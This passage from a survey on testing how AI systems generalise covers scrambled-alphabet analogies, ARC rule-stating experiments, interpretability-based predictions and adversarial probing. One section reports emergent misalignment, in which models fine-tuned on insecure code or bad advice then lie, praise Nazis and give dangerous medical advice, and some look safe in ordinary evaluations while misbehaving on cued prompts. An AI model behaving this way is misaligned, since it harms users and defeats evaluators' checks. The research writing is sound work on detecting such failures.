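The three methods look much the same when tested only on exact recall. Prompting is far ahead when the test uses a new story, but it comes last when the test uses an unrelated problem.

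The score with prompting barely fell when the story changed, so the model was not just matching words. The example was unlikely to help at the fourth level, since a solution to the maze contains little that is useful for planning bus journeys, but the model did worse with it than with no example. Randomly chosen examples also lowered the score at every level, perhaps because the model tried to adapt a solution that didn't fit. Adding a worked example to every prompt could therefore make the system worse at problems the example doesn't match.

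In practice, the system also has to find the matching example. When software chose it by comparing the texts of the problems, it found the right one for only 47.5% of the retold problems, and the pass rate on retold problems fell from 63% to 44%. A language model that read all 64 candidates in full found the right one every time. An evaluator who supplies the example by hand hasn't tested this part of the system.

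Fine-tuning on reference solutions raised scores by 35 points on the original problems but only 2 on the retold ones. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort the failed attempts by cause. The base model chose an unsuitable algorithm 116 times on the original problems and 177 times on the retold ones, compared with 62 and 172 for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model had apparently learned which algorithm went with which text, and most of the benefit disappeared when the text changed. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the benefit, with 44 such errors on the original problems and 125 on the retold ones.

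The C++ results have a different explanation. On average, 17.6% of the fine-tuned model's C++ programs did not compile, compared with 5.5% after reinforcement learning. Imitating Python solutions had made the model worse at writing C++, so its low score at this level doesn't mean that it had lost the ability to solve the problems.

Hints can help show whether a model fails because it can't solve a problem or because it doesn't recognise that the example's solution applies. When the prompt contained only the example's code, the model solved 64% of the retold problems. Telling the model that the two problems had the same solution raised this to 72%, and adding an outline of the algorithm raised it to 80%. Neither addition helped on the last two levels.

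A change to a training method can also leave scores on near tests about the same but lower scores on far tests. Zhang and colleagues added short hints about the algorithm to the problems used in reinforcement learning. The model then reached 60% recall in 60 or 70 training steps instead of 170, and did about as well as before on close variants with a new language or a new story. But on the far test, which used other problems from the same family, it scored 22% or 23%, compared with 33% without the hints.

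Most of these results come from one small model. When the researchers repeated the main comparison on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score with prompting again fell sharply, from 63% on the new story to 11% on the same family. But this time the example raised the score on unrelated problems, from 3% to 13%, rather than lowering it. The advantage of reinforcement learning at long distances is also uncertain. With 64 problems per level, a pass rate of 30% has a margin of error of up to 11 points either way, and when the researchers used 256 problems, all the methods had similar scores on the last two levels. The same steps may not be hard for a much larger model, or in a field where no program can check the answers.

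### Letter strings in a scrambled alphabet

Changing a test can also make it require an extra skill that it isn't meant to measure. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether scrambling the alphabet does this in a well-known test of analogies.

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave GPT-3 problems such as "If a b c d changes to a b c e, what should i j k l change to?" Most people answer i j k m. GPT-3 outperformed the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of problem, and Webb, Holyoak and Lu concluded that an ability to reason by analogy had emerged in it.

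However, the ordinary alphabet appeared many times in GPT-3's training data, so the model might have relied on familiar sequences. A *counterfactual task* can check for this by keeping the procedure but changing a convention familiar from training. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) introduced the term, with examples such as arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12. GPT-4 and other models of the time did better than chance on most of these tasks, but their results suggested that they relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conventions.

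Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, applied the idea to letter strings. They used an alphabet that began x y l k w b f z, and each change skipped a letter, so that x y l k became x y l b. GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six types of problem, while 121 undergraduates still did well. The other two types only required deleting or rearranging letters already in the string. Hodel and West concluded that GPT-3's earlier success probably came from its training data.

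Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, varied how much the alphabet used in the problems differed from the ordinary one, by moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, people's accuracy stayed roughly level as the alphabet became less familiar, while the accuracy of three GPT models fell, most with symbols. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75% on these problems and GPT-4 averaged 45%. The contrast was weaker on problems with an added complication, such as a reversed string, where people scored only 36% and GPT-4 27%.

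To check that the models could follow the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell asked them which letter came before or after a given one. GPT-4 was right at least 97% of the time, even for letters that had moved. Yet it often failed to use the new order in an analogy, which Lewis and Mitchell took as evidence that it lacked a robust, general ability to make analogies.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, blamed counting instead. They argued that solving these problems requires converting letters into positions in the new alphabet, and that language models were bad at counting along a list. GPT-4 correctly stated the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time. It solved 21.7% of the analogies by itself, but did about as well as people when it could write and run code. The same system scored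 22.5% when told not to use code, so the improvement came from the code. Written reasoning without code helped less.

Looking up the letters' positions was left to GPT-4, and a 2024 preprint of the reply describes what happened when it didn't do so. On problems that required extending a sequence by skipping a letter, the model got nine out of ten wrong because it treated the next letter as the right one without running any code. In the tenth, it used code to measure the gap and got the answer right.

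Lewis and Mitchell, who had seen the preprint, objected that nobody needs to know that b is the sixth letter of an alphabet to see which letter follows it. They had designed the altered alphabets to test whether a system understands "next" and "previous" in general, and a system that must translate everything into numbers seems to lack that understanding. Webb and colleagues regard the translation as a legitimate way to make an unfamiliar problem familiar, which people also do.

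The two sides' checks are compatible because they measured different skills: GPT-4 could name the next letter but couldn't measure the gap between letters. Difficulty with counting is therefore a plausible explanation for failures on problems that skip a letter, but a weaker one for other failures. It also doesn't obviously explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. In number puzzles laid out as a grid, moving the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random position lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 81% to 48%, while people did slightly better. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4 or people.

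Some of the answers scored as errors were also reasonable. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w in Hodel and West's alphabet. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth gives the same result. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h, while swapping gives h a q r j, which counts as an error. Such alternative rules accounted for 38% of GPT-4's errors with code, and for 39% of people's errors in earlier work by Lewis and Mitchell.

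Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the scrambled-alphabet test to five more recent models, with 600 problems in each column:

| Model | Adjacent letters | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
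| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

Four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people averaged on the harder version in the experiment by Webb and colleagues. The models' averages combine very different scores on different kinds of problem. On the harder version, Qwen3.8-27B repaired only 3% of sequences that contained a wrong letter, and Kimi-K3 only 48%.

These scores show that the best models can now handle a scrambled alphabet, but not why GPT-4 failed. Long and colleagues don't report whether any of the models could run code. They also used a single alphabet, and Webb and colleagues had put their problems online, so the newer models may have trained on them. An evaluator repeating the test should make up a new alphabet and decide beforehand whether the claim is about the model alone or the model with its *harness*, the surrounding software that lets it run code.

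### Small datasets that show what a model assumes

The tests so far compare a system's answers with the correct ones. When a few examples are consistent with several answers, an evaluator can instead look for a pattern in the answers the system prefers. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, developed an *inductive bias probe* for this purpose. It tests whether a trained model has learned a particular description of the world, such as the rules of a game or the laws of physics.

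Take a model trained on the moves of Othello, a board game in which different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The evaluator labels each position 0 or 1 at random, gives the model a small set of move sequences with these labels, and records its answers for other sequences. The labels mean nothing, but they depend only on the position, so a model that thinks in terms of positions should give two sequences the same answer if they end in the same position. The evaluator repeats this with many random labellings and calculates two scores:

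respecting positions = P(same answer | same position)

distinguishing positions = P(different answers | different positions).

Both are needed because a model that always answers 0 gets a perfect score on the first and zero on the second. Because the labels are random, even an ideal learner gives two different positions the same answer about half the time, so its second score is about 0.5.

The Othello models had only a weak tendency to follow positions and instead tended to group them by which moves were legal next. That information is enough to continue a game with legal moves, as their training required, but positions with the same legal moves can have different pieces on the board.

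For planetary orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated solar systems, with the coordinates of the sun and planets as input. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of examples in which the answer was the gravitational force on a planet. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to

m₁m₂ / r²,

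where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A model whose predictions rested on this law should need few examples to learn the forces. Instead, its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsensical laws, and a different one for each sample of solar systems.

The model had passed a demanding test on new cases without learning a rule it could reuse. Part of the error may come from missing information, though. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the coordinates may not be enough to calculate the size of the force. The Othello result doesn't have this problem, since the moves fully determine the position.

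Models that did better on the probe also did better when fine-tuned for new tasks that depended on the same underlying description. The probe needs no access to the weights, and it works the same way for a language model that receives the small datasets in its prompt. But the evaluator has to propose a description to test, and can't tell from a low score what the model relies on instead.

### Learning more than the examples were meant to teach

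A system can learn too little from its examples, but it can also change in ways that nobody intended. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to write insecure code when asked for help with Python. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (2026) recounts. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, and no test of the model's code would have revealed it.

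Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that such effects fade with distance from the training data. They fine-tuned models of 14 to 32 billion parameters on insecure code or on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and then gave them 822 ordinary user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. GPT-5.4 rated the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 100. The researchers measured distance in the original model, before the harmful training, as

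1 − cos(a, c),

where *a* is the list of numbers by which the network represents a prompt, *c* is the average of these lists over the training prompts, and cos is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Before the harmful training it was −0.07, so the pattern was not just a property of the prompts. The −0.73 somewhat overstates the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts and used the layer of each network that gave the best correlation, though the pattern held across many layers. Format mattered as well as subject. When the researchers presented the same harmful content as code instead of advice, harmful answers to ordinary questions were about half as common.

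An evaluator can therefore estimate before training which other uses are most at risk, and test those first. But a correlation between averages can't show that any particular distant prompt is safe. These experiments also changed the models' weights using whole datasets, so they don't show that a few harmful demonstrations in a prompt would have the same effect.

Harmless examples can also have side effects. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a correct solution to one programming problem made the small model worse at unrelated ones. Removing the example from the prompt ends that damage, whereas the effects of fine-tuning persist. An evaluator can detect side effects in both cases by comparing the system's performance with and without the examples on tasks they should not affect.

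Some of those tasks have to resemble the training examples on the surface. *Conditional misalignment* examined three remedies for models trained on harmful data: mixing in a larger amount of harmless data, training on harmless data afterwards, and adding an instruction to the harmful examples that makes the behaviour seem acceptable. After these remedies, a model could look safe in ordinary evaluations but still misbehave broadly when prompts contained cues from the harmful training. If the training examples were Python tasks, the evaluator should therefore ask the model a medical question both in plain English and in the format of a Python task.

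## Whether a system holds the rule or only finds the answer

Most of the tests so far judge a system by its answers to new cases. An evaluator can also ask the system to state the rule, have it use the same rule for different tasks, or look for signs of the rule inside the network. Researchers have tried the first two approaches mainly on one kind of visual puzzle.

The AI researcher François Chollet published these puzzles in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each one shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. The second grid in each pair is a transformed version of the first, and the solver has to work out the transformation and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each starting grid contains several coloured shapes, and the transformation removes the highest and lowest ones. An answer counts only if every cell is right. People usually see the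 grids as pictures, while language models usually receive them as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

### Asking for the rule

Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a collection of simpler puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test cases. The researchers asked three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) for both the transformed grid and the rule in words. They also had grids and rules from people who had solved the same puzzles as pictures. They then sorted the rules by hand into intended rules, unintended rules that fit the demonstrations, and incorrect rules that don't fit them. When four members of the team independently sorted 192 of the rules, any two members agreed on about 85% on average.

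For the puzzle about the highest and lowest shapes, one person's rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave essentially the same rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit that stood for the colour, and remove the first two. This fits every demonstration, but it gave the wrong grid on the test case. It also depends on an arbitrary code, so renumbering the colours might change which shapes it removes, even though the pictures would look the same. o3 proposed removing all the smallest shapes, which didn't fit the demonstrations.

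When the grids were written as digits and o3 could run Python code, it got 75.6% of them right, slightly more than the human average of 73%. But about 27% of its right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is less certain because nearly a fifth of the rules behind people's right answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those answers raises the figure to about 9%.

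The percentages that Beger and colleagues give for o3 also show how well each kind of rule worked:

| Rule stated by o3 | Test cases | Right grids |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 275 | 96% |
| Unintended, but fits the demonstrations | 137 | 55% |
| Incorrect | 65 | 35% |

Some of this difference may come from the puzzles, since a hard puzzle could lead to both a strange rule and a wrong grid.

An unintended rule can pass every available test. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, the solver had to find the shape at the bottom of the pile, but Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. This rule works on the demonstrations and all three test grids, but would fail on a similar puzzle in which the bottom shape filled more of its rectangle than another shape did.

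With images, grid accuracy instead understated how often the models had found the rule. o3 produced the right grid in 29.2% of cases but stated the intended rule in 40.0%. For Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%, and for Claude 6.9% and 14.4%. The gap arose because the models often misread the picture, for example by getting the grid size wrong.

All this assumes that a stated rule is evidence of how the model got its answer. Beger and colleagues checked whether each rule described the grid that came with it, and found that 92% to 98% did with digits and 94% to 97% with images. A model that invented unrelated explanations would match less often. But different rules can produce the same grid, so a match doesn't prove that the model followed the rule it stated. The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran 48 of the test cases three times, the rule fell into the same group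 all three times in only about 55% of them, although the overall share of rules in each group was stable. A stated rule is therefore better evidence about one attempt than about a consistent way of solving the puzzle.

Beger and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their comparison with people. People saw colours while the models saw digits, and people given digits might take numerical shortcuts too. Nobody has tested this. The researchers reply that others had treated high scores on these same digit grids as a sign of humanlike abstraction, and that their results undermine this inference regardless of how people would have done with digits. That fairly defends the narrower claim, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between 27% and 7% comes from the format. When o3 worked from images, 30% of its right answers still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. This suggests that digits don't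 explain the whole gap, although o3 could run image-processing code that may have turned the pictures back into numbers.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

If a model relies on the digits as numbers, it should do worse when they are replaced by characters with no numerical order. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues substituted "!" for 0, "?" for 1 and so on in the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the current name of the original ARC, and its harder successor ARC-AGI-2. They ran GPT-5.2 twice on each version:

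| Puzzles | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The puzzles are logically identical in both columns, so the scores with digits overstate how well GPT-5.2 solves such puzzles in general. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, meaning that training on ARC puzzles had adapted the model to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may instead be harder for a language model to process. Lewis and Mitchell saw little change when they replaced digits with symbols in simpler puzzles for GPT-4, but this is only weak evidence against the second explanation because the model and the puzzles were different. Shuffling the digits among the colours would be a cleaner test, because it would change the numerical patterns but keep the familiar format.

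### Defining a concept and using it

A correct statement of the rule may not be enough either. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe how GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognized that its own line didn't rhyme. They call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend.

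Their argument concerns what an exam can show. People misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions that nobody with any of the usual human misunderstandings would answer entirely correctly. In symbols, let F be the set of ways in which people interpret the concept and f* the correct one. A set of questions S can serve as a keystone if

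for every f in F, if f agrees with f* on all of S, then f = f*.

The exam uses the same idea as Goldman and Kearns's shortest list of examples that singles out one rule in a class. Here the class is human interpretations, so the exam may fail for a learner whose rule lies outside that class. A language model, for example, could pass with a misunderstanding that no person would have.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They gave seven models 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they still failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and 40% of those that required editing one. They were also wrong about 28% of the time when recognising examples, which the paper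 reports as 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

These models are now old, and the experiment had no human comparison group. The researchers looked at the models' mistakes and judged that a person who understood the concept would not make them. That is plausible for rhymes, but many students can recite a definition in game theory and then misapply it. The researchers also found that requiring correct uses as well as a definition made the keystone only modestly better at predicting further uses.

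### Five uses of one rule

Three of the researchers behind the ConceptARC experiment brought this idea to ARC. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave models the demonstrations from a puzzle and had them use its rule in five ways:

- write a Python program that carries out the transformation
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule, with no mistakes
- make up a new pair that follows it
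- repair a pair that contains an error
- work backwards from a transformed grid to a possible starting grid.

A model received each job in a fresh conversation. The researchers had one program for each puzzle that generated new examples and another that applied the intended rule, so they could score all five jobs automatically. They tested five models on the 400 training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, and on 50 new puzzles that they made by hand. In the table, "ordinary" is the percentage of puzzles with a correct grid and "all five" is the percentage on which the model passed every job:

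| Model | ARC-AGI-1, ordinary | ARC-AGI-1, all five | New puzzles, ordinary | New puzzles, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 58.2 | 45 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 37.6 | 64 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 46.6 | 31 | 6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 20.6 | 24 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 38.6 | 17 | 2 |

On ARC-AGI-1, scores fell by 25 to 52 points when a model had to pass all five jobs. The ranking of the models also changed. Gemini and Claude were almost level on the ordinary test but 21 points apart on the five jobs. Kimi came last on the ordinary test but scored nearly twice as high as MiniMax on the five jobs.

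On the new puzzles, no model passed all five jobs more than 8% of the time. The ordinary scores were also much lower there, which may be because the puzzles were harder or because the models had not trained on them, as some had on ARC-AGI-1. The researchers kept a new puzzle if at least one colleague who hadn't designed it could produce the right grid, but they didn't measure how people would do on the five jobs, so there is no human score for comparison. All the models also ran with low reasoning effort, and removing Claude's thinking budget cut its score on ARC-AGI-1 from 37.6% to 21.8%.

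### How much of the fall is arithmetic

A system that passes each of five independent tests 80% of the time will pass all five only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so some drop is inevitable when a system must pass every test. GPT-5.4's pass rates on the five jobs ranged from 73.6% to 85.1%. Multiplying them gives 34.0%, but it actually passed all five 46.6% of the time. The other four models also did better than the product of their pass rates, because a puzzle that is easy in one job tends to be easy in the others.

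GPT-5.4's hardest job was writing the program, which it did correctly for 73.6% of the puzzles. If all its failures had fallen on the same puzzles, it would have passed every job on that same 73.6%. About 11 of the 38 points it lost are therefore due to that job being harder than the ordinary test. The other 27 are due to it failing different jobs on different puzzles, which could mean that it only partly grasped many rules or that it made random slips.

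Testing the same puzzles again helps to show how common slips are. Beger and colleagues picked 20 fairly complex puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five jobs, and gave it ten new versions of the jobs for each. It passed 70% of the versions on average, and passed all ten on five of the puzzles. Some decline was to be expected, because the puzzles were chosen for the model's earlier success. But a system with a steady 70% chance of passing each version would pass all ten on only about 3% of puzzles, and GPT-5.4 did so on 25%, so it had apparently mastered some of the rules and not others.

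The programs were much more stable. The researchers ran the original programs on up to 10,000 more grids, without asking for new ones, and no verdict changed. A program applies the same steps every time, whereas a model has to work out the rule again in each conversation. If a task can be written as code, an evaluator may therefore learn more by asking for a program and testing it.

A separate experiment on 20 such puzzles compared variety with repetition. Giving GPT-5.4 each of the five jobs once exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, while giving it a single job five times did so in 20.2%. Both approaches used five tests, so the extra 5.3 points came from variety. The difference is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on the job of making up a new pair, without which the figures are 15.0% and 14.4%. The experiment covered only one model and 20 puzzles, so it is weak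 evidence that testing a rule in different ways reveals much that repeating the same job would miss.

Beger and colleagues also argue that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. They took the cases in which a model's program was right about the demonstrations and the test grid, and compared the program with the model's answers in three other jobs. On ARC-AGI-1, the program agreed with 99.1% of the right answers but only 21.1% of the wrong ones. A correct program and a wrong answer will nearly always disagree, so the model's error rate after writing a correct program is more informative than this contrast. By the published counts, the model was wrong on 7% of the pairs it had to judge, 16% of the pairs it made up and 10% of the grids it worked backwards from. These are real inconsistencies, but they are between separate attempts, because the model could not see its program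 when it did the other jobs.

### Puzzles with more than one right rule

Every score so far treats one rule as correct, although a few demonstrations usually fit several. In an ARC puzzle that Beger and colleagues use as an illustration, every grid is 3 × 3 and has one grey cell in each row, whose position determines the row's new colour. An existing generator for this puzzle extends the rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. This extension is reasonable, but nobody could be sure of it from the demonstrations. Only about 3% of the models' programs passed when the researchers tested them on examples from this broader collection of generators. The researchers therefore used generators that stay close to the original examples, so the main results provide little evidence about whether a model could extend a rule further.

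Ambiguity causes the most trouble when a model has to judge whether a new pair follows the rule. If a pair breaks the intended rule but follows another that also fits the demonstrations, a model that accepts it loses a point for a defensible answer. Human errors are especially likely to cause this, because people often go wrong by following a plausible alternative. On the new puzzles, GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted 47% of the pairs that contained a human error, but at most 3% of the incorrect pairs made in other ways, such as changing the colour of a patch. Some of the 47% may be subtle mistakes that the model overlooked and others fair readings of the puzzle, but the scores can't distinguish between them.

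Adding distinguishing inputs to the demonstrations would reduce the problem, but only for the alternatives the evaluator has thought of. A system may still follow a rule nobody expected, as when Gemini sorted shapes by the digits of their colours.

### Looking for the rule inside the network

Two rules that give the same answers on every test may still produce different internal activity in a network. An evaluator with access to that activity might be able to use the differences to predict failures on new kinds of input. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*.

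One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. The natural algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit, then answers "yes" if both are true. To find where the network represents one of these checks, the researchers run the network on two prompts and copy part of its internal activity from the first to the second. Suppose the limits are $5 and $10, and the item costs $8 in the first prompt and $3 in the second. The right answer to the second is "no", because $3 is too low. If the copied part carries the result "above the lower limit", the network's answer to the second prompt should change to "yes". When copying has the predicted effect across many pairs of prompts, the researchers conclude that they have found the check.

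They then use it to predict whether the model's answer to a new prompt is correct, in a method they call *counterfactual simulation*:

1. Run the model on the new prompt and save the part of its activity that carries the step.
2. Insert this part into the model while it processes *k* other prompts that it is known to answer correctly.
3. Work out from the algorithm what the answer to each of these prompts should now be.
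4. Calculate the share of the k answers that match.

A high share suggests that the model computed the step cleanly on the new prompt and that its answer can be trusted, while a low share suggests that the answer came from something else. The evaluator can check this without knowing the right answer to the new prompt.

The researchers compared this with two common methods. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its answer. The other trains a simple classifier, or *probe*, to recognise right and wrong answers from the network's activity at the end of the prompt, whether or not that activity affects the answer. The scores below are the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

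| Method | Usual price format | Changed currency |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe at the end of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was the best of the three methods on familiar prompts but nearly useless after a change that should have made no difference to the task, so an evaluator who chose a method by its score on familiar prompts would have chosen wrongly. Counterfactual simulation performed best under eight of ten such changes across five tasks, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods.

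Counterfactual simulation didn't always do better than confidence. In a test of whether a model follows an instruction to withhold information about Harry Potter, confidence scored 0.931 on longer prompts and counterfactual simulation scored 0.860. Confidence was also slightly better on familiar questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Huang and colleagues explain that the MMLU questions share little except their format, so there is no detailed algorithm to look for.

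This dependence on a known algorithm is the main obstacle to using the method on few-shot learners. Somebody has to propose the steps, find them in the network and confirm them with transplants for each task, and a few-shot learner gets a new task with every prompt. The method could help a company that uses the same demonstrations millions of times, but not one that wants assurance about any task its customers might invent. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which most users of commercial models don't have.

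### Signs that predict a rule without carrying it out

Huang and colleagues conclude that the most reliable signs are the parts of the network that cause the answer. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, found useful signs that do not cause the answer. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses. In the training data, every string either was properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. A model could succeed by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. All 270 scored at least 99% on new strings of the same kind.

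The nesting rule and the counting rule disagree about strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. On these strings, some models followed the nesting rule and others the counting rule. A few followed neither and accepted any string that began with an opening parenthesis. They can't have relied on this shortcut for familiar strings, or their scores there would have been much lower, so a test on familiar strings could not have revealed it.

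The researchers then looked at *attention heads*, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier symbols it draws on. In some models, a head distinguished positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones from other positions. Models with a head that did this on familiar strings were more likely to apply the nesting rule to unfamiliar ones. Yet when the researchers disabled these attention patterns, models with the most common type of head followed the nesting rule *more* closely. The pattern was a sign that the model had learned the rule, even though it interfered with applying it.

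Huang and colleagues predicted which answers of a single model would be right, while this experiment predicted which rule each of many models had learned. To establish that a pattern reliably indicates a model's rule, researchers need many comparable models whose rules they already know. That is feasible with tiny transformers but not with models that cost millions to train. Switching off part of a network can also mislead an evaluator who tests only familiar strings. In this experiment, disabling the attention patterns lowered accuracy on those strings by only 0.6 points on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones.

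There is still little evidence from stronger models. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a competition on olympiad mathematics. Entrants receive a problem that a model has solved and must predict, partly from the model's internal activity, whether the model will also solve altered versions, such as a geometry problem with different side lengths. Guessing would be right half the time. In early trials on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe reached at most 58% and a classifier based on the model's confidence 69%, and both figures varied considerably between subsets of the data. For problems like these, an evaluator can get a more dependable answer by generating the altered versions and running the model on them, which is how the organisers determine the correct predictions.

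## Searching deliberately for cases that fail

An evaluator who generates new versions of a problem can draw them at random or pick the ones most likely to make the system fail, a method called *adversarial probing*. Evaluators use random tests to estimate how often a system fails, and adversarial probing to find out whether it fails at all and under what conditions.

### What 300 random cases can miss

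Suppose a system that routes complaints fails on 0.1% of them. The chance that 300 random complaints include none of these is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

The system therefore has about a 74% chance of a perfect score. If it gets one, the evaluator could correctly conclude that the failure rate is below 1%, but a company with a million complaints a year would still misdirect 1,000 of them.

Suppose that complaints vary in ten features, such as a foreign address or a request for a refund, and that the system fails only when all ten are present. If each feature occurs independently in half of all complaints, one complaint in 1,024 has all ten. A guided search starts with any complaint, adds or removes one feature at a time, and keeps each change that lowers the system's confidence in the right department. If every feature lowers that confidence a little, the search finds a failure within 11 tests.

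The search is quick only because the system's confidence changes before the system fails. If confidence stays level until all ten features are present, the search may have to try all 1,024 combinations. An evaluator can then instead guess which shortcut the system uses and write cases where that shortcut fails.

### Test sets that defeat shortcuts

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, did this for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models used three shortcuts, and wrote templates for pairs on which each one gives the wrong answer:

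| The model answers "yes" if the second sentence is | Pair on which this fails |
|---|---|
| made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

Mosbach and colleagues later used the resulting test set, HANS, to catch word-matching. Ordinary data rarely contain pairs for which this shortcut fails. Only 261 of the 392,702 training pairs in MNLI, the dataset the models learned from, contradicted it, so a random sample of 300 would contain none about 82% of the time. All four models that McCoy and colleagues tested did well on MNLI's own test, but on most kinds of pair where the shortcuts fail, they got less than 10% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

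The same training procedure can also produce models that differ widely on such cases. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a language model from 2018. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", they scored from 0% to 66.2%. An evaluator therefore has to test the copy that people will use on such cases, because another copy with a similar score on the ordinary test may follow a different rule.

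Training on HANS-like pairs removed most of the failures but could also create a new shortcut. When the added passive pairs all had the answer "no", BERT got every passive pair whose answer was "yes" wrong. These models are all old, and newer ones may have been trained on HANS itself, so an evaluator today should write new pairs.

### The search that beat superhuman Go programs

HANS depended on people guessing the weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) instead had a program search for one. They trained it to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network to predict the replies, but had no access to the weights.

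The attacker needed about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that far surpassed the best human players, but the attacker itself lost to human amateurs. It lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

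KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions of this kind. The original attacker then lost all 50 games against one repaired version. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, even though KataGo searched much more deeply than in those 50 games.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three more thorough repairs:

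- **More training on ring positions.** A new attacker still won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, and did so by capturing a larger ring.
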